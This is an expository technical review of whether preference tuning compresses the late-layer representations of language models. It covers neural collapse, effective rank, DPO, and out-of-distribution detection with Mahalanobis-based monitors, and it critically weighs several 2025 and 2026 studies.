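# Does preference tuning collapse late-layer geometry and weaken a language model's awareness of unfamiliar inputs?

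## What preference tuning, neural collapse and out-of-distribution detection are

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to favour the better kind. This shapes the model's tone, helpfulness and readiness to refuse. It also changes the vectors of numbers that the model computes between prompt and answer. One hypothesis is that preference tuning squeezes these vectors, in the layers nearest the output, into a smaller and more regular arrangement. This would resemble neural collapse, a pattern researchers first described in image classifiers, and the tuned model would be worse at recognising inputs unlike its training data.

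### The training sequence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The release includes data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training on a further 100 billion tokens improved the models' mathematics, code and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, extended them to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer the user.

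Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference tuning usually follows. The Olmo developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and training reinforces the attempts that pass. RLVR is not preference tuning, because its reward comes from a fixed rule rather than from comparisons between responses. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLVR and applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable constraints. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, uses the same sequence of SFT, preference tuning and RLVR.

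Post-training takes much less time than the training before it. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Post-training took roughly nine of those days, even though the team ran each of its stages several times.

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant mixes the effects of every training stage in between. Lambert and colleagues released separate checkpoints after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, so researchers can measure the model just before and just after preference tuning and attribute the difference to that stage. Ettinger and colleagues also released models trained with RLVR directly from the base model, so researchers can study RLVR without prior preference tuning.

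### From hidden state to next token

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the hidden state, which in large models is often several thousand numbers long. "Late layers" here means roughly the last third of the stack.

At the top, the model compares the final hidden state $h$ of the latest token with a weight vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Those weight vectors, stacked as rows, form the unembedding matrix. The dot product $w_v \cdot h$ is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

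$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{u} \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

An image classifier ends with the same operation, but with a weight vector for each image category. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, treat next-token prediction as classification with one class per token, which makes it sensible to ask about neural collapse in a language model. But the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, the model Tülu 3 is built on, has around 128,000 tokens, while the standard image benchmarks have between ten and a thousand categories.

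### The preference loss

The older method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out as the starting point for their own. Someone compares two responses to a prompt $x$ and prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser). A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number $r(x,y)$ such that the probability of preferring $y_w$ is

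$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The penalty keeps the language model's outputs in the range where the reward model is still accurate, and guards against mode collapse, in which the language model gives one high-scoring answer to everything.

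Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a reward model. The optimum of the RLHF objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to a response and the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss is then

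$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes this probability as the product of the next-token probabilities along the response. The frozen reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ is positive, and a larger value ties the model in training more tightly to the reference.

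At the first step the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is then 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.474. Lowering the preferred response by 1 and the rejected one by 6 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. The gradient pushes the two responses in opposite directions, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The formula has no term for how hidden states are arranged or how the model treats unfamiliar inputs, so any effect of preference tuning on either is a side effect.

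### Measuring the spread of hidden states

To measure the arrangement of hidden states, a researcher runs $M$ prompts through the model, records one hidden state for each, and subtracts their average. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's hidden state because it draws on the whole context and directly determines the next-token probabilities. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix $F$, and their covariance matrix is $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}F^\top F$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, are the covariance spectrum.

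Effective rank condenses the spectrum into one number, a soft count of the directions in use. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives its share $p_i$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each hold a share of 0.25, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because it counts every direction with any variance.

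The participation ratio serves the same purpose with a different formula, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2$. It also gives 4 for the even shares, and about 1.06 for the uneven ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the two measures can diverge when many small eigenvalues follow a few large ones, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail. For example, if one direction holds half the variance and 500 others hold a thousandth each, the effective rank is about 45 and the participation ratio about 4. A change confined to the tail could therefore alter the effective rank a lot and the participation ratio very little.

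Comparing figures across papers requires two further cautions. First, the name RankMe refers to two different measures. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for effective rank, used there to judge image models. That version normalises the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, whereas Li and colleagues use the name for the version with the eigenvalues themselves. Taking square roots gives the small directions larger shares, so the shares that gave 1.18 above give about 2.2 under the other convention. Second, Garrido and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare runs of the same method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

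Small samples are another source of error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that they make the usual estimate of the participation ratio too low. For a true value $\gamma$, measured on $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded coordinates, the reciprocal of the estimate averages about $1/\gamma + 1/P + 1/Q$.

A researcher can record every coordinate of a language model's activations, so the remaining concern is the number of prompts. If the true participation ratio is 500, measuring it on 500 prompts would give about 250. Two checkpoints with the same participation ratio can therefore appear to differ if they are measured on different numbers of prompts.

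A third way to describe the spectrum is by its slope. Li and colleagues find that the eigenvalues of language models roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Below, compression means a fall in effective rank or a steeper spectrum.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a much more specific condition than compression. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, of three architectures on seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. During this terminal phase the error is already about zero but the loss keeps falling. They recorded the last-layer vector of each training image, the mean vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and the overall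 mean $\mu_G$. With $K$ classes, four things happened together as training went on:

1. The variation within each class vanished. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, which is the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all images, went to zero, so that every image of a class landed on the same point.
2. The class means spread out into a simplex. Measured from $\mu_G$, they reached equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached $-1/(K-1)$. Two classes point in opposite directions, three sit at 120 degrees to one another, and in general this is the widest separation that all pairs can have at once.
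3. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class means, up to a change of scale.
4. The classifier's decision became the nearest-mean rule, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closest.

Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial perturbations improved during the same phase as the collapse, although the word "collapse" suggests damage. They measured the geometry on training images, so the four properties describe where the network places familiar inputs and don't establish where it would place an unfamiliar one.

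Wu and Papyan list the conditions that neural collapse in its original form needs: no more classes than the dimension of the vectors plus one, equal numbers of examples per class, no conflicting labels for near-identical inputs, and training continued past zero error. Next-token prediction on ordinary text meets none of them. Preference tuning is a different task with different data, so this does not settle whether neural collapse can occur there. But a researcher who reports neural collapse in a language model has to say what the classes are. They might be next tokens or kinds of prompt, such as requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse.

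Effective rank uses no class labels, so it cannot separate neural collapse from other kinds of compression. A fully collapsed classifier with $K$ balanced classes has $K-1$ equal nonzero eigenvalues, so its effective rank is $K-1$. For two classes that is 1, the strongest compression possible. For a thousand classes it is 999, which could be higher than before the collapse. A spectrum can also be heavily compressed without neural collapse. With eigenvalue shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for instance, the examples of each class may be scattered all along the main direction. To identify neural collapse, a researcher has to measure the variation within classes against the distance between them.

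Neural collapse is different from three phenomena with similar names. In model collapse, generative models degrade because they train on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns against confusing it with neural collapse. Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a model's answers. In feature collapse, a model maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same representations as familiar ones, which matters a great deal for out-of-distribution detection.

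### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model or detector was trained on, and OOD detection is the task of telling such inputs from familiar ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control in a scene it has never encountered.

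The concern for language models is that safety training covers only the situations its developers anticipated. If the model or a monitor detects an unfamiliar situation, it can ask questions, decline or pass the case to a person instead of carrying on as usual. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists domain shifts, rare cases and adversarial inputs as situations where even very large models still give confident wrong answers.

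A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold on the score separates familiar from unfamiliar. By the usual convention familiar inputs count as the positive class. Researchers mostly report two figures:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) explains it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.
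- The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that slip through as familiar when the threshold lets in 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better.

A detector with a good AUROC can still have a high false positive rate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, trained an image classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on pictures of house numbers. Using the classifier's highest class probability as the score gave an AUROC of about 90%, but at 95% recall of the familiar photographs, about 68% of the house numbers also passed as familiar.

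Their own score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's vector lies from the mean of familiar data and scales the distance by the data's spread in each direction. With several classes the score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector for input $x$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the class means and within-class covariance estimated from training data. Suppose familiar data has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An input that lies 5 units from the mean along the wide direction is half a standard deviation out, which is unremarkable. The same 5 units along the narrow direction make five standard deviations. Ordinary distance treats the two inputs alike. In the house-number test the Mahalanobis score alone brought the false positive rate down to about 45%, and with two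 refinements, a small adjustment to the input and a combination of scores from several layers, to under 4%.

Language models rarely have a neat set of classes, so *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) fits a single mean and covariance to final-layer hidden states from safe conversations. It is hard to define what is unfamiliar to a model trained on a large part of the internet, a problem that image researchers mostly avoid. The paper defines it relative to the post-training data, arguing that this is where a model learns which behaviour is acceptable.

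Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different ability from OOD generalisation, which means performing well on them. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations, and tested it on 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. When they added a Mahalanobis detector, the combination flagged 98.4%. The guard model generalised correctly, and the detector correctly flagged the conversations as unlike the training data. (The test contained no harmful Swahili conversations, so it is not clear that the guard model would have caught one.) Whether 98.4% is a success depends on the purpose. Yang and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the content is of a new kind, from covariate shift, where familiar content arrives in a new form, and say that most systems should cope with new forms and not reject them.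 When Feng and colleagues added 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's familiar data, the share flagged fell to 7.6%.

### The question in three links

With these definitions, the account of preference tuning comes apart into three claims, each of which calls for its own measurement:

1. Preference tuning contracts the late layers. To test this, a researcher compares effective rank or the slope of the spectrum before and after the stage, on the same prompts and with the same formula.
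2. The contraction is a form of neural collapse. This takes a choice of classes, and evidence that variation within them shrinks relative to the distances between them.
3. The contraction harms awareness of unfamiliar inputs. Here the comparison is of detection or behaviour before and after, on inputs that really are unfamiliar to the model.

Each claim can be true without the next. Late layers could compress without neural collapse if one direction, such as the one separating formal from casual replies, came to dominate the variance while examples within each class stayed as scattered as before. Neural collapse could also be complete without harming detection. If familiar inputs sit in tight clusters and unfamiliar ones fall in the empty space between them, the unfamiliar ones are easier to spot. Detection suffers only if there is also feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs are drawn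 into the same clusters as familiar ones.

Contraction alone does not imply a loss of awareness either. The Mahalanobis distance gives most weight to the directions in which familiar data varies least, so an input that departs from that data along a direction holding 1% of the variance can stand out sharply. A loss of awareness also doesn't require contraction, since training on confident answers could teach a model to sound confident whatever its hidden states look like.

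"Awareness" can mean that an outside detector can tell from the model's hidden states that an input is unfamiliar, or that the model expresses doubt in its answer. A model may show the first without the second, and it may also express doubt when a detector fitted to one of its layers finds nothing.

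## The case that preference tuning compresses late layers and hides unfamiliar inputs

If a difference between two prompts never changes which kind of response wins, the preference loss does nothing to preserve that difference in the model's representations. The worry is that the late layers, which are closest to the output that the loss scores, lose such differences and come to represent many different prompts in nearly the same way. If one of the lost differences is between a routine request and an unprecedented request in similar words, the tuned model would treat the unprecedented request as routine, and a detector reading its late layers would miss it too.

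The evidence for this argument comes from measurements of where alignment training takes effect in a model, an experiment on models that went through several rounds of post-training, and older work on uncertainty in image classifiers. No single study covers every step of the argument.

### Contraction in the final layers

Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, compared base models with their aligned versions layer by layer, using two measurements. One describes how a layer's hidden states are spread out. They record one hidden state per prompt, by default for 64 prompts at a time, centre them, and compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the resulting matrix. They leave out the largest tenth and fit a power law to the rest:

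$$\sigma_k \approx C\,k^{-1/\alpha}$$

Das and colleagues interpret a larger $\alpha$ as contraction, meaning that more of the variance lies in fewer directions. They discard layers where the fit is poor.

The other measurement is about predictions. Normally only the last layer's hidden state meets the unembedding matrix, but a researcher can multiply any layer's hidden state by that matrix and see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique is known as the logit lens. If layer $\ell$ gives the probabilities $p$ and the next layer gives $q$, the transport between them is

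$$T_\ell = 2\arccos\Big(\sum_v \sqrt{p_v\,q_v}\Big),$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and $\pi$ when they have no token in common. Take a vocabulary of two tokens. A layer that moves the probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10 has a transport of about 0.93. Moving from 90/10 to 95/5 takes only about 0.19. Low transport in the last layers means that the model has nearly settled on its next token before it reaches the end.

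To combine the two, Das and colleagues divide the transport by $\pi$ and add up the changes over the last ten of a model's $N$ layers:

$$\Delta = \sum_{\ell=N-9}^{N}\Big[\big(\alpha_\ell^{\text{aligned}}-\alpha_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\big(T_\ell^{\text{aligned}}-T_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)\Big]$$

$\Delta$ was positive for all five reported model families, ranging from 0.119 for Qwen to 0.184 for Phi-2, and the change was usually largest in layers 27 to 30. During DPO training, layers 21 to 30 received between 56% and 64% of the total gradient magnitude, compared with a third if it had been divided evenly over thirty layers.

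They then tried to make the pattern go away in Phi-2:

| Version of Phi-2 | $\Delta$ | Total transport, layers 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.184 | 0.221 |
| Fine-tuned evenly across all layers | 0.077 | 0.343 |
| Reward modelling without DPO | 0.063 | 0.372 |
| Layers 21–30 randomised | 0.051 | 0.406 |

Randomising ten layers would disrupt almost any pattern, so the last row is weak evidence. The reward-modelling row is more useful because it suggests that the preference objective itself produces most of the effect.

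This result directly supports the claim that preference tuning compresses late layers only if a larger $\alpha$ means that the singular values fall off faster, and the paper is inconsistent on that point. In the fitted formula the exponent is $-1/\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes them fall off more slowly and spreads the variance over more directions. With 64 prompts, the fit runs from about the 7th singular value to the 63rd, and raising $\alpha$ from 1.4 to 1.7 lifts the 63rd from 21% of the 7th to 27%. The abstract instead defines $\alpha$ as the slope itself, in which case the same rise would cut the ratio from 4.6% to 2.4%. The main text interprets $\alpha$ as the abstract does, but an appendix states that $\alpha$ increases when the tail decays more slowly. If the fitted formula produced the published curves, the late layers expanded.

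The transport result doesn't depend on this, but it doesn't show compression, because a model's next-token prediction could stabilize early while its hidden states stay widely scattered. Since $\Delta$ adds the two changes and the published table doesn't separate them, a positive value could come entirely from transport. The values are also small. Phi-2's 0.184 is a sum over ten layers, or about 0.018 per layer.

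The comparisons also don't isolate preference tuning. The list of checkpoints pairs base models with their instruction-tuned releases, such as Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the models in each pair also differ by supervised fine-tuning. (The list includes Mistral, which doesn't appear in the results, and omits DeepSeek and Qwen, which do.) Das and colleagues acknowledge that each comparison combines differences in data, compute and training schedule, and they recommend experiments that change only the objective.

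*GRAFT*, a related audit of alignment's effect across depth, comes closer to such a comparison. It uses four pairs of models, each with an instruction-tuned model and one that has also gone through preference tuning. DPO appeared to act in a lower-dimensional subspace than RLHF, though *GRAFT* says this observation needs causal follow-up. The result is consistent with compression but doesn't establish it, because a change confined to a few directions lowers the effective rank if those directions already held most of the variance and raises it if they held very little.

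Findings also differ on which layers change. *GRAFT* finds the change at different depths in different models, and *Alignment is Localized* (2025) traces the preference effect in one small model to a middle layer. Other measurements show effective rank rising under DPO.

Das and colleagues regard late contraction as a good sign. Across ten model variants, five base and five aligned, a higher overall score on their diagnostic went with less compliance with harmful requests (a rank correlation of −0.85). In Phi-2, the rate of harmful compliance fell from 24% to 8%. The correlation is weak evidence, since we would expect aligned models to refuse more whatever their geometry. The score is also hard to reproduce, as the published weights and components give about 0.44 for Phi-2, while the paper reports 0.779. Das and colleagues suggest that a model that loses its late contraction, for example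 after merging or further training, is likely to become more brittle when inputs shift. This is contrary to the worry that contraction hides unfamiliar inputs, but they did not test it.

### What repeated post-training costs

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a model loses something useful if its late layers contract. Without such evidence, the contraction could be harmless, since a model that has learned to answer politely may no longer need the directions it lost.

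The experiments trained small open models in several successive stages and measured the hidden states after each one. Most of the work used Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, with two other models of about a billion parameters as checks and a 7-billion-parameter model to test the effect of scale. Training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small low-rank correction to them. A low-rank correction could itself cause low-rank representations, so one additional run trained all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model.

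Every checkpoint processed the same 12,000 texts, each made up of a prompt and a fixed response, drawn equally from general instructions, mathematics, code, safety, long reasoning and factual writing. Because the texts are fixed, any change in effective rank has to come from the model. After each stage, a copy of the checkpoint was also trained on an unseen task with a small, fixed budget. Its performance on that task, called the future-task score, measures how easily the model can still learn.

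The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Effective rank here is a fraction of the hidden state's full dimension. Anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between hidden states, so it rises as they point in more similar directions.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| After general SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
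| After code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| After safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| After a refresh stage | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

Rank and future-task score rise and fall together across the training stages. The refresh stage, a short return to general instruction data, brought the rank back to 0.64 and the score to 65.2, close to where the model had been after code training, when its rank was 0.63. If longer training alone had caused the earlier drop in score, the refresh should have lowered it again. But general instruction data might help with a new task for reasons unrelated to rank, and the refresh changed both the training data and the rank.

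Liu and colleagues explain the link with a simple model in which the new task depends on telling examples apart along some direction in the hidden states. The number of examples needed to learn the task grows roughly as $1/\sigma_v^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along that direction. If earlier training has cut this variance to a quarter of its original value, the model needs about four times as many examples. Otherwise, it has to change its earlier layers to recover the direction, which risks disturbing what it learned before.

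All the training stages in the table are SFT, including the safety stage, so the table is evidence about post-training in general. Preference optimization appears in a different sequence, where a DPO-style stage follows general SFT and SFT on long reasoning. Liu and colleagues state that this stage amplifies anisotropy because it widens the margin between preferred and rejected responses, but their tables don't include it. Higher anisotropy would not necessarily mean lower effective rank. If every hidden state shifts by the same vector, the states can point in more similar directions while their covariance and effective rank stay the same. The study computes anisotropy with and without this common shift, which would help distinguish a shift from a drop in effective rank, but the values for the preference stage are not available.

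The compression is also mild. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536-dimensional hidden states, so a fall from 0.74 to 0.58 means going from about 1,140 directions in use to about 890. Neural collapse, by contrast, leaves only a few tight clusters. Liu and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle and late layers. They also report less collapse in the larger Qwen model. On safety data, an index combining several of their measures was 0.50 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Whether the trend continues in much larger models is unknown.

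The core runs on the small models used three random seeds, but the tables give no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference such as 66.8 versus 64.9 is noise. The tables report results for the refresh stage but not for the study's three other remedies, which are mixing in 5 to 20% of earlier or general data, penalising hidden states that point in the same direction, and penalising LoRA updates that reuse the directions of earlier ones.

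The entropy of the model's next-token predictions is more relevant to unfamiliar inputs. On the fixed texts, it fell from 4.34 to 3.21 over the four SFT stages. If entropy was measured in nats, that is equivalent to going from about 77 equally likely tokens to about 25. A model that becomes more confident about everything will also be more confident about unfamiliar inputs. But the figure is an average over six kinds of text, most of them close to what the model had just been trained on, where greater confidence may be justified.

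### Feature collapse and distance awareness

Neither study explains how a contracted layer would hide an unfamiliar input. That part of the case comes from research on uncertainty in image classifiers, and it starts from a simple observation. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state for input $x$, and let $D$ be any detector that reads only that hidden state. If a familiar input $x$ and an unfamiliar input $x'$ have the same hidden state, then

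$$h(x) = h(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(h(x)) = D(h(x')).$$

Feature collapse occurs when a model maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same hidden state. No detector that reads only that state can recover the difference, however sophisticated it is or however much data its designers had. This gives the compression argument its force, because a poor threshold or a badly estimated covariance can be fixed afterwards, but this loss cannot be fixed from the hidden state alone.

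The same holds for the model's own answer. The next-token probabilities depend on the input only through the final hidden state, so two prompts with the same final hidden state get the same probabilities. The model is then as likely to begin its answer with "I'm not sure" for one prompt as for the other. Close hidden states also give close scores, because the score of token $v$ differs between the two prompts by at most $\lVert w_v\rVert\,\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert$.

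Ordinary training can produce feature collapse because it rewards a network for ignoring information that doesn't help with the task. A classifier that separates cats from dogs by ear shape doesn't need to represent wheels, so it may place a toy car with pointed ears among the cats. Preference tuning might cause a similar problem if the model learns to sort prompts into those it should help with and those it should refuse. It could then represent an unusual request that looks harmless on the surface much like a typical prompt it should help with, losing the features that made the request unusual.

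The proposed remedy was distance awareness. A model is distance-aware if its uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the training data, and for this the hidden states have to preserve distances at least approximately. The usual way to state the requirement is the bi-Lipschitz condition. For some constants $0 < a \le b$, and for every pair of inputs,

$$a\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,d(x,x'),$$

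where $d$ is a meaningful distance between inputs. With $a=0.5$ and $b=2$, two inputs at distance 10 must end up between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound prevents the opposite fault, in which a trivial change to an input throws its hidden state a long way off and makes a familiar input look strange.

Residual networks, which include today's language models, can be constrained to meet the condition. Each layer adds a correction to its input, $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g(h_\ell)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c<1$, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.1$, ten such layers preserve at least about 35% of the original distance. With $c=0.5$, the guarantee drops to about 0.1%, which is too little to help in practice. Two methods from 2020 use these ideas. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) penalises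 a classifier during training when its output responds too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits how far each layer can stretch distances and adds an output layer whose uncertainty grows away from the training data.

Standard preference tuning includes no such constraint. The reference model in the DPO loss limits how far the probabilities of responses move, but the hidden states of two prompts can still move closer together without much change in the probability of any response in the training data. Choosing $d$ for text is also hard, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewording a whole paragraph can leave its meaning unchanged. A test of preference tuning could instead use the distance between hidden states at an earlier layer as $d$, and check whether the late layers bring together prompts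 that the middle layers kept apart.

The argument is limited because feature collapse in one layer affects only the detectors that read that layer. Earlier layers may well keep information that the last one loses, and a detector can combine scores from several layers, as Lee and colleagues' image detector did. A language model also holds a hidden state for every token in the prompt, so a detector can use the other tokens to distinguish two prompts whose states match at the final token. The model, however, predicts its next token from the last layer's state at the final token. If compression does damage only in the last layers, it should harm the model's answers more than a well-placed outside detector.

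### From contraction to missed inputs

Suppose that the late layers really do contract under preference tuning. Whether unfamiliar inputs become harder to spot still depends on how they move relative to the familiar ones. Take a direction along which familiar prompts have a standard deviation of 2, and an unfamiliar prompt that lies 10 units from their mean, five standard deviations out. Tuning might then do any of the following:

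- shrink everything by half, so that the spread is 1 and the unfamiliar prompt lies 5 units out, which is still five standard deviations;
- halve the spread to 1 but pull the unfamiliar prompt in to 2 units, which is two standard deviations and easy to miss;
- shrink the spread to 0.5 and leave the unfamiliar prompt at 5 units, which is ten standard deviations and easier to catch than before.

In each case, the familiar prompts lose variance along this direction, and measuring effective rank on them could show the same kind of drop. Only the second case is feature collapse. Some researchers have found the third in image classifiers, where tighter clusters improved detection.

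The case therefore depends on the assumption that preference tuning pulls the representations of unfamiliar prompts inward faster than it tightens those of familiar ones. Das and colleagues drew their prompts from a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, which resembles alignment training data, and included no unfamiliar inputs for comparison. Liu and colleagues tested learning on new tasks, performance outside the training domain and calibration, but not whether the model or a detector could tell that an input was new. Their argument about variance also doesn't automatically apply to detection, because a low-variance direction that is poor for learning can be excellent for a Mahalanobis detector.

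A researcher could test the assumption by measuring, at each layer, how far unfamiliar prompts lie from familiar ones, relative to the spread of the familiar ones, before and after preference tuning an SFT checkpoint.

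## The case that preference tuning spreads representations out

Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of final-layer representations through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter assistant built on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose during SFT and rose further during DPO, the preference-tuning stage. Only RLVR, which is not preference tuning, lowered it and so compressed the final layer.

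### Effective rank through SFT, DPO and RLVR

To follow the change within each stage, Li and colleagues re-ran the published SFT and DPO recipes with the original settings and saved checkpoints along the way. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint, took the last token's hidden state at the final layer for each passage, and computed the effective rank and the slope $\alpha$ of the spectrum. During DPO, the rank rose steadily and the spectrum became flatter, both signs that the representations were spreading out. Sample size can't explain the trend, because every checkpoint processed the same number of passages.

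The evidence comes from one training sequence on one base model. Li and colleagues repeated their measurements on different subsets of text but did not repeat the training with other random seeds. They also show the post-training results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the rise is hard to compare with other studies.

They call a rise in rank "entropy-seeking" and a fall "compression-seeking", after phases they had found in pretraining. Early in pretraining, the rank drops sharply. It then grows two- to threefold while the model memorises short phrases, and falls again as the model gets better at questions that depend on longer context. Across the pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-12B, an older open model, accuracy on a science quiz had a correlation of −0.84 with effective rank. A lower rank often accompanied a better model, so a rise under DPO does not by itself show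 that the model has improved.

Li and colleagues also found the pretraining phases in the middle layers and concluded that the final layer is enough to track them. They checked this only for pretraining, so the layers below the final one could behave differently after post-training.

### The contrastive explanation

Li and colleagues explain the rise under DPO by the form of its loss. Write $\hat r = \beta\log\rho$ for the scaled log-ratio of a response, the quantity inside the DPO loss. The loss on one pair is then

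$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}.$$

This is a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for scoring a positive example above one or more negative examples. Here the preferred response is the positive example and the rejected response is the only negative. Researchers had already found that contrastive training raises effective rank in image models. In SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, the positive pair is two altered copies of one photograph and the negatives are other photographs. The score is the similarity between the network's vectors for two images. To distinguish each photograph from all the others, the network has to spread their vectors over many directions.

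The analogy is weaker than the matching formulas make it look. SimCLR's loss compares different inputs and pushes their vectors apart, whereas DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. The DPO loss doesn't directly separate one prompt from another, but effective rank was measured across different texts. A single rejected response also constrains the representations much less than SimCLR's many negatives do. If every preferred response in the data were more polite than the rejected one, a model could lower the loss on every pair by using a single direction for politeness.

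SFT also raised the rank, even though its loss does not compare preferred and rejected responses. Some or all of the rise might therefore come from something both stages share, such as training on a broad mixture of conversations.

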